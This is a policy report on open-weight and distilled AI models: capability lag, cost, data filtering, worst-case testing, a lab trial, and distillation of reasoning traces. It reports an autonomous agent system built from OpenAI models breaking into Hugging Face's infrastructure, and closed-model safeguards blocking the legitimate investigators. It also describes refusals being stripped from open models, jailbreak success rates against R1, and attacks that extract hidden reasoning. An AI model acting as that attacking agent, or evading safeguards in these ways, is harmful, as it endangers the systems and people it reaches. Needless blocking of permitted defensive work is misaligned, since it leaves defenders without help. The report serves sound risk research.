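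Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an independent analysis that Epoch published in October 2026, estimates a somewhat longer lag. It finds that GLM-5.3 matches the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The scores come from Epoch's cyber index, which draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits. The two estimates can both be right, because Fasano and colleagues date the arrival of a type of ability and Barry compares overall scores. An open model may be able to build some complete exploits well before it can build them as reliably as the first closed model did. The earlier date is safer for defenders to plan around, since an attacker may need only one working exploit.

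A government deciding how soon to prepare for a biological threat would need separate measurements of biological ability, because neither the cyber estimates nor the general ones measure the lag in biology. AISI says its results support no inferences about other capabilities. The lag can differ from the average even for harmless skills. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly on which open models trailed by about seven months.

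### Whether the gap widened in the autumn of 2026

Late in 2026, several press reports suggested that Chinese open models were falling further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projected that the gap could reach nine months because of reported chip shortages and tighter defences against distillation, compared with Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months. The same article describes Epoch's estimate of six to seven months as a gap in "intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and the closed model Claude Opus 5.5, but Epoch measured only cyber capability and matched GLM-5.3 to the closed frontier of half a year earlier.

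Tom's Hardware also cites Intelligence Index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This 18-point gap isn't directly comparable with the 9-point gap in June, when *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the end of the year, scored lower than GLM-5.2 had in June, which makes sense only if the later version of the index is harder. On the Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind.

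The estimates below are in order of publication.

| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General index, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
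| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 months at release, 3.1 months on December 3 |

For general capability, the measured lag stays between two and four months, and the figures do not show it widening. For cyber, the October figure is at the top of AISI's July range, but it comes from a different organisation using different tests. The cyber lag may have grown, and the April jump is a reason to expect that, but the evidence is so far too thin to establish it.

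The lag could grow even if controls on chips or distillation were not working, for example because closed developers sped up or a Chinese company postponed a release for commercial reasons. A four-month lag is also not enough to tell whether open developers keep up by copying closed models, which a rule on leading developers could hinder, or by making the same advances on their own.

### What it costs to run and to train a matching model

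The lag measures when a capability becomes available, but an attacker also has to pay to use it. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of tasks that an open model and its closed counterpart both solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model it matched | Cost per task | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | 2.5 |
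| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | 45 |

The cost of a given level of cyber performance thus fell by a factor of 2.5 to 45 in four to five months. Two comparisons with such different results are weak evidence of a yearly trend. Advertised prices include each company's profit margin or subsidy, and DeepSeek charges far less than Z.ai for a model of roughly similar ability. AISI also ran the open models through other providers, so it may have paid different prices. Still, the comparison shows that an attacker who waits a few months may pay much less, in addition to escaping the closed developer's monitoring.

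Some dangerous uses are already cheap. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks for about $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. In August 2025, Epoch found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. If that still holds, a new capability reaches people who can rent powerful hardware after roughly three to seven months, and people with only a good home computer some months later.

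Training costs determine who can build a model that matches a frontier model and which laws apply to it. Epoch's estimates of training compute allow a rough check on how quickly efficiency improves.

| Closed model | Score and compute | Later open model | Score and compute | Time between releases | Fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.0, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 653 days | 6-fold |
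| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 142.0, 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 142.2, 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 93 days | 8-fold |
| Grok 4 | 147.4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2, 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 202 days | 86-fold |

The first pair gives a 2.8-fold improvement a year, the same as the rate for algorithms in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. This is an underestimate, because DeepSeek-V3 scored well above GPT-4. The other two pairs would give yearly rates in the thousands, which are not good evidence of a trend in algorithms. Grok 4 used an exceptional amount of compute for its score, and Epoch labels that figure speculative. A follower may also have learned from a stronger model's outputs, in which case its own training compute is only part of the compute used to create the capability. Ball's figure of 400 percent a year lies between these extremes. Forecasts of when a particular capability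 will become affordable should therefore use a wide range, and separate the pace of new algorithms from the savings available to a company that is catching up.

The levels of compute are more informative than the rates. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and less than a tenth of the states' threshold of 10²⁶. GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 used less. The estimates are uncertain, and newer open models may have used more. But if Epoch is right about DeepSeek V4-Pro, it was not a frontier model under any of the American laws, even though it matched the best closed models from five months earlier on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. The European Commission would also have needed grounds other than compute to classify it as a systemic risk.

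## Experiments on what open weights pass on

Someone who downloads a model gets its abilities without the filters and monitoring of a hosted service, so the only safeguards that remain are those built into the weights. Developers have tried to build them in by training models to refuse dangerous requests and, more recently, by keeping dangerous material out of their training data.

### Refusals and monitoring

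In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice found that the refusals trained into Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 could be removed in minutes (Curry, 2026, *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*). The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) quotes the maker of one removal tool, who claimed that people had used it to produce over 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. One user may account for many downloads, but people who couldn't have altered a model themselves can easily get a version that someone else altered.

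A model can lose its refusals without becoming less capable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss could keep its scores on general benchmarks while refusing almost no unsafe requests.

Refusals in hosted models also fail. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes TamperBench, a tool that runs the same range of attacks on different open models. The researchers found significant vulnerabilities, but Rambhatla, the laboratory's director, cautioned that closed models may share them.

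The larger difference is in what the developer can do after a failure. Anthropic found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 to produce recipes for chemical weapons and alerted Moonshot, but even a fast correction would not have reached copies on private machines.

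Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with companies that host ready-to-use open models, since these companies know which models their customers run. This would miss anyone who runs the model on their own hardware or on an ordinary rented server.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to withhold knowledge that stays in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out from the start. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and removed documents on dangerous biology from some models' training data.

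The filter worked in two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, such as the names of topics in pathogen research. This caught about 8 to 9 percent of all documents. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove. The two stages together added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document.

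O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on harmless topics closely related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original set, against 25 percent for guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder version, where the model never sees the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension were no worse than those of a model trained on unfiltered data.

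The filtered models also resisted later fine-tuning on the missing material. They remained substantially resistant through 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid one of those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. A business that adapts a filtered model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

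The protection fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A further safeguard lowered their performance, but no combination of defences the researchers tried withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. They observe that a person who can find the paper could also read it without the model. Even so, a model that explains a difficult paper may save a novice a good deal of work.

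Ten thousand steps is also modest in absolute terms. The longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two chips, and extending them would have cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be scarcer than computing power, since the related but harmless documents and questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make. If they are right, filtering would protect better against an individual than against a government laboratory, which already employs people who could write the missing material.

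The experiment leaves open whether filtering works for frontier models. The models it tested were small, had no training as assistants, and were not competitive with other open models of their size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Wallace and colleagues report discouraging evidence from gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halved several biological datasets, yet it did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because the two models may have differed in other ways, and halving a dataset removes much less than excluding a topic. It does show that a developer can reduce the biology in a model's training data without making the model noticeably worse at biology.

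Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, and they cite other research in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably prevent toxic behaviour. Much of a model's skill at cyberattacks is general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product.

Only the original developer can filter the training data, and it has to do so before the main training run. A duty to filter would therefore have to depend on something known in advance, such as spending or planned compute. It would protect the public only while no equally capable unfiltered model is available, since anyone looking for dangerous help could download that one instead.

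### Testing the worst case before release

Most developers of open models have tested how often the released version refuses harmful requests. Those tests give little evidence of how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training it further, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure that directly. Before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025, they trained the larger of its two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

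They compared the result with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A model weaker than o3 would therefore probably be below that level too. For biology, they also compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to show what people could already download.

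| Test | Specially trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge not found in textbooks | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Level with all three |
| Solving problems in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
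| Four outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking challenges for professionals | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | No comparison |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability of open models but would not substantially advance it. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and found that even the specially trained versions did not reach the High level in biology or hacking, and OpenAI then released the weights.

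OpenAI was judging its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. However, its researchers gave the rival open models no special training, which worked against the company because it probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance in dangerous capabilities than it was. Other choices could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training data was fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The researchers also had to finish before the release, while attackers have years to find better methods.

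The hacking results soon became outdated. Extra training barely helped, partly because gpt-oss failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Developers work to fix these weaknesses in every new model, whether or not they are interested in hacking. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated attacks without hints. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 completed the first eleven steps of a 32-step attack in the AI Security Institute's tests. The two sets of tests differ, but finding one open model harmless is little evidence that the next will be.

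No common standard requires other developers to test this way. *Beyond the Binary* notes that in 2025 Meta released the weights of its most advanced models without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. It also notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

The comparison with other open models is an estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor and colleagues developed the idea into a procedure for assessing misuse. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily new defences could follow, and states the remaining uncertainties. They applied the procedure to seven earlier studies of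 misuse and found six incomplete. For example, some researchers had shown that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but had not asked whether a web search would have found it too.

The procedure gives different results for different harms. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and the harm was already happening.

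How much an open model adds to an attacker's capabilities depends on the baseline. One that can plan a cyberattack adds a great deal compared with a library, but almost nothing compared with an equally capable open model released last month. A closed model is a harder baseline to use, because what an attacker can get from it depends on how well its safeguards work. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what a skilled attacker might get by evading the closed model's safeguards. This comparison leaves out the risk of losing the account, which an attacker faces when using o3 but not when running gpt-oss at home.

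A baseline of existing open models can only rise, because nobody can recall them. Suppose that a test of help with biological weapons runs from 0 to 100, that experts consider 80 seriously dangerous, and that the best open model scores 50. Six developers then release models in turn, each scoring five points higher than the best one available. Each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, as when developers relax safeguards one after another, but the sixth model scores 80. Wallace and colleagues warn of this outcome in their own paper and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

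Replacing the moving baseline with a fixed one only partly helps. If every developer had to compare its model with the original score of 50, the sixth would see that its release would complete a 30-point rise. By then, however, a model scoring 75 is already public, so the sixth developer, like the five before it, is right that holding back its own five points would achieve little.

A rule covering all six developers could prevent the whole 30-point rise, so a government considering one should count the combined effect of the releases it could stop, even if each developer would be justified in ignoring the others' share. If the rule covers only three, the other three can still raise the score from 50 to 65, or further if they make larger advances. The marginal-risk argument against a rule therefore gets weaker as the rule covers more of the developers who could release such a model.

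The three American state laws avoid part of the problem, because their exclusion for information available elsewhere doesn't count a rival's model as a source. But the exclusion covers only information, not a model's ability to carry out an attack by itself.

Risk doesn't always rise with capability, because defences can improve too. If every supplier of synthetic DNA screened its orders, a model scoring 80 might be less dangerous than one scoring 60 is now. Kapoor and colleagues therefore include new defences in their procedure. They acknowledge that the procedure can't detect threats nobody has thought of and offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

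### Novices in a laboratory

Making a biological weapon takes much more than answering questions on a biology test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models help beginners with the physical work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, so comparing the groups directly measures what the models add to existing tools.

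For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without the classifiers that companies normally use to block dangerous biological requests, so the participants were closer to users of an open model than to ordinary customers.

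Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with some tasks. In the group with models, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.6.

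This is evidence that access to a capable model was not enough to give beginners a virologist's skills. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because watching someone handle cells teaches things text does not. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A real attacker would also face obstacles that the researchers had removed for participants, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

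The result is weaker evidence that models don't help at all. The researchers sized the trial expecting about 19 percent of the internet group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also say that the trial does not estimate the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40 percent of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work. A trained biologist might have gained more, because an expert can recognise bad answers and ask better questions.

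The models are also old by the field's standards. Most dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks of the trial. By April 2026, open models such as Kimi K2.6 had roughly caught up with the best models the participants had used, but only a new trial could show what beginners can do with later systems.

The trial's results are no reason to worry less about cyberattacks. Its participants struggled because a model can't do laboratory work for them. An attack on a computer network needs no laboratory work, and an AI agent with the right tools can carry it out itself.

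### Open models in defence

In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged that a combination of its models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

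Hugging Face first tried to investigate the breach with Anthropic's closed Opus and Fable models. The investigation required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked much of the work, as The Stack reports from the disclosure. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also describes. They ran it on their own machines, so they did not have to send evidence of the attack to another company.

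The case shows a drawback of relying on closed models. A safeguard that can't distinguish investigators from attackers will sometimes block investigators, while attackers may have found a model that doesn't refuse. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, calls this an "asymmetric disadvantage" for defenders and expects it to grow as open models improve. More than 70 companies argued similarly for open models in a letter that July, though Anthropic's chief executive disputed part of their argument. The attacking models were also closed and belonged to a large developer, so keeping weights private had not prevented the attack.

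This is only one case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Developers can also help defenders by giving them selective access. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted users access to its models' security capabilities. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, recommends this kind of access over removing the safeguards. It would let a developer help defenders while keeping its monitoring, but only organisations approved in advance would benefit. A small hospital under attack may not be on the list, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can keep an open model ready.

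Defenders gain less from open models in biology than in software security, because attack can be easier than defence in biology, as in Pilz and colleagues' example of a toxic agent. A model that finds a software flaw can often help write the fix, which the software's makers can send to users within days, whereas a cure would still need trials and factories. An open release could therefore be worth its risks in one field and not in the other, but a developer who publishes a model's weights makes them available for both.

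A temporary delay might preserve some of the benefit. GLM-5.2 was about a month old when Hugging Face used it, so a rule delaying each new open model by six months would have left the investigators with an older one. The older model might have been good enough to analyse records of an attack, which is probably easier than carrying one out, but there is no evidence either way from this incident.

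## Experiments on what distillation passes on

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent distillation. How much the student model learns depends on how much of the teacher's output the student's developer can see and how capable the student already was.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a score and converting the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, instead trained student models to match all of a teacher model's probabilities, including the very small ones. In their example, an image classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times higher than it assigns "carrot". Unlike the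 label "BMW" alone, these ratios show the student which things resemble each other.

Trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, as *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes, so the small values hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues solve this with a "temperature", T, that evens out the probabilities. An option with score z_i gets the probability

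p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities, and a higher one brings them closer together. Training then adjusts the student to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = (1 − w) × T² × H(p, q) + w × H(y, q₁)

p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, q₁ is the student's at temperature 1, and y is the correct answer. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p_i ln q_i, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the target's. The weight w on the correct answer is usually low. Raising the temperature weakens the teacher's influence on training by a factor of about T², and multiplying by T² offsets this.

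Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three words has to complete the sentence "She poured the coffee into a". In the training text, the next word is "cup".

| Word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 73% | 59% |
| mug | 3 | 27% | 36% |
| shoe | −1 | 0.5% | 5% |

One student might match the teacher's probabilities exactly, while another swaps those for "mug" and "shoe". If training uses only the correct word, both have a loss of −ln(0.73), or about 0.32, so nothing corrects the second student. At a temperature of 2, the cross-entropy with the teacher is 0.83 for the first student and 1.45 for the second. With w set to 0.1, their total losses are 3.00 and 5.24, so training pushes the second student to give "mug" a higher probability than "shoe".

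This extra information can greatly reduce a student's errors. On a test of reading handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student. After they corrected the student's general reluctance to answer "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. Leaving a dangerous topic out of the training examples may therefore not prevent a student from learning it, although digits are a far simpler case than biology or hacking.

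Customers of a closed model see its text but not its probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). The student can then only learn to predict the words the teacher wrote, by minimising −Σ ln q(next word | the words before it) over the collected answers. In the coffee example, the teacher would write "cup" about 73 times in 100 and "shoe" about once in 200. Someone who asked the same question thousands of times could estimate these probabilities. But long answers soon diverge, so a distiller rarely gets more than one sample of the next word after the same text.

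### Why reasoning traces teach more than answers

Suppose a student model learns from a teacher model's answer to 17 × 24. It learns one fact if the answer is only the number 408, but if the answer includes a trace that works out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then adds them, it learns a method that also works for other numbers.

Traces on hard problems are much longer. DeepSeek's R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on mathematics contests held in 2024 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The student is trained to predict each of these tokens, whereas the final answer may be a single number. The traces also include checks and abandoned attempts, which people often leave out of their written solutions. Guo and colleagues consider this one reason that human solutions are not always the best training material.

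A student model could discover similar methods through reinforcement learning, but it would learn less from each attempt. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the student gets one right-or-wrong signal for thousands of tokens of reasoning. Distillation gives feedback on every token, so it uses computing power much more efficiently, as Lu argues in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025).

Traces can also mislead a student model, because a convincing trace may reach the right answer by a faulty shortcut. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a contest in which about 4,000 teams tried to improve the reasoning of the same open model. Many of the best teams checked or repaired their traces before training on them. Distillers can do this more easily for mathematics and much of programming, where a program can test the result, than for the design of a laboratory experiment.

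### From copied style to copied reasoning

Gudibande and colleagues tried to imitate ChatGPT by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on its answers to all kinds of questions. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitations' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the same models before this training, and sometimes did worse. One imitation answered a technical question in ChatGPT's usual format, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but got the content completely wrong. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers helped little, while starting from a larger model helped a lot.

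Imitating a single skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers about facts found in Wikipedia, and a student model trained on them soon came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions. This matters for misuse because an attacker may want only one skill. But recalling short facts is much simpler than breaking into a network, which combines many skills.

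In January 2025, DeepSeek reported far larger gains in reasoning. Its researchers fine-tuned several smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, instead of distilling R1 into it. The table gives percentage scores for single attempts. GPT-4o was a closed model without training in long reasoning.

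| Model | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32 billion parameters, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning instead | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
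| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics but well below it in science and coding, so distillation from a good teacher did not make it a strong general model. None of the students in the table matched R1. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. They did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models, though they expected it would have improved them substantially.

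Several differences between the two studies could explain why one found mostly style and the other found ability. DeepSeek's students began as stronger models and learned from reasoning traces rather than ordinary chat. They also had 800,000 curated samples, compared with fewer than 90,000 conversations and answers in the broad imitation of ChatGPT. The tests differed too, and a better method can help a student that already knows algebra solve new problems but cannot supply a historical fact it never learned. Gudibande and colleagues had expected imitation to be more useful to someone with a strong base model. Because so many things differed, the two studies cannot show how much each one contributed.

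Researchers also disagree about what traces teach a student that it could not learn by itself. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, cites conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves reasoning more. DeepSeek's own experiments suggest that this depends on the student's size. Its full-sized base model rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the same mathematics contest through reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to copy. The 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47 percent with the same kind of training. A company with a large base model may therefore save time and money by distilling, while a group with a small one may depend on a teacher. If so, a ban on distillation that everyone obeyed would set back small developers more than the large ones closest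 to the frontier.

### OpenAI's comparison of traces and visible outputs

The R1 results measure general reasoning, but a government would want to know whether distillation transfers dangerous skills. OpenAI tested this for hacking and described the results on November 20, 2026, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Every training run started from the same pretrained student, and the teacher worked on coding and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version of the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions that users normally see. The other had access to the teacher's exact reasoning traces.

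After fine-tuning, the student that learned from the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. After both students received further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. With less computation, the student that learned from visible outputs did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the condition as higher "inference budgets", meaning that the limit was on computation used to answer questions, not to train.

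This reversal may occur because a student that copies exact traces probably learns to reason at length, which is useless if the student reaches the length limit before answering. In its contest, NVIDIA found that some traces contained the right logic but were too long for the limit. If this explanation is correct, hidden traces matter most for attackers who can let a model work on one target for a long time, and much less for those who want many cheap attacks.

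The amount of reinforcement learning also matters. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, calls this stage "lightweight". A well-funded company would train its student for longer, and the student trained on visible outputs might then catch up at every level of computation. The exact traces could equally provide a better starting point for long training, and the experiment does not show which would happen.

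OpenAI designed the study, ran it on its own models, and has a commercial reason to keep rivals from learning from its models' reasoning. It also reported a condition in which the advantage disappeared, which makes its account somewhat more credible because that result weakens its case. The results support its conclusion that protecting traces can limit the transfer of cyber capabilities, but they don't show that doing so prevents it.

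Comparing the two students shows only how much the exact traces add. Measuring the danger of visible outputs requires comparing the student trained on them with the untouched base model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model solves 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks, the student trained on visible outputs solves 50 percent, and the student trained on exact traces solves 55 percent. Hiding the traces would then prevent only 5 of the 35 percentage points that distillation could add. If the student trained on visible outputs solved only 25 percent, hiding the traces would prevent 30 of the 35.

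### Whether safeguards pass to the student

OpenAI warns that a student model can acquire another model's abilities without the safeguards that control their use. Filters and account monitoring run outside the model, so a student trained on its answers cannot acquire them. These external safeguards can provide most of the protection. When Guo and colleagues tested R1 with prompts designed to defeat its refusals, it gave unsafe responses to 85.9 percent of them on its own and 4.3 percent with an external risk-control system. A student that imitated R1 perfectly would not inherit that system, so its rate would be the higher one.

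A student model could in principle learn refusals from its teacher, because it learns whatever its examples contain. But the distiller chooses the examples and has a strong incentive to discard refusals. If all the examples are ordinary programming tasks, the teacher had little reason to refuse any of them, so the student learns to program without learning what to refuse.

An experiment on censorship supports this reasoning indirectly. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) studied the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash, which censored politically sensitive questions about China far more than matched questions on other subjects, by 45 points on the paper's scale. Models trained on its outputs became better at financial reasoning but censored no more than the American model they had started from. Refusing to discuss politics differs from refusing to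 help with a weapon, but developers add both restrictions through training, and here the skill transferred without the restriction. Yu and colleagues work for CTGT, which released one of the resulting models, so they had an interest in showing that it was free of censorship.

Yu and colleagues also trained a model on its own outputs, and it scored the same as the one distilled from the Chinese teacher. Some of the improvement that people attribute to a stronger teacher may therefore come from training on a narrow subject. Tests of distilled models can exaggerate the teacher's contribution if they omit this comparison.

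A student may keep refusals from its own base model, but people can easily strip refusals from open models, which suggests that these would not stop a determined attacker. Any other protection depends on the student's developer. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American assessment found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not block offensive cyber work and that the model helped develop exploits without refusing. Moonshot denies having made Kimi K3 by distillation. Whether or not it did, the assessment shows that a capable model can reach the public with little protection against such requests.

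### How well defences have worked

OpenAI's defences became much more effective in its own tests. Automated attackers that adapted to the model's responses recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. Their success rate at obtaining reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent, as OKDIARIO reports. The figures combine results from six attacking models.

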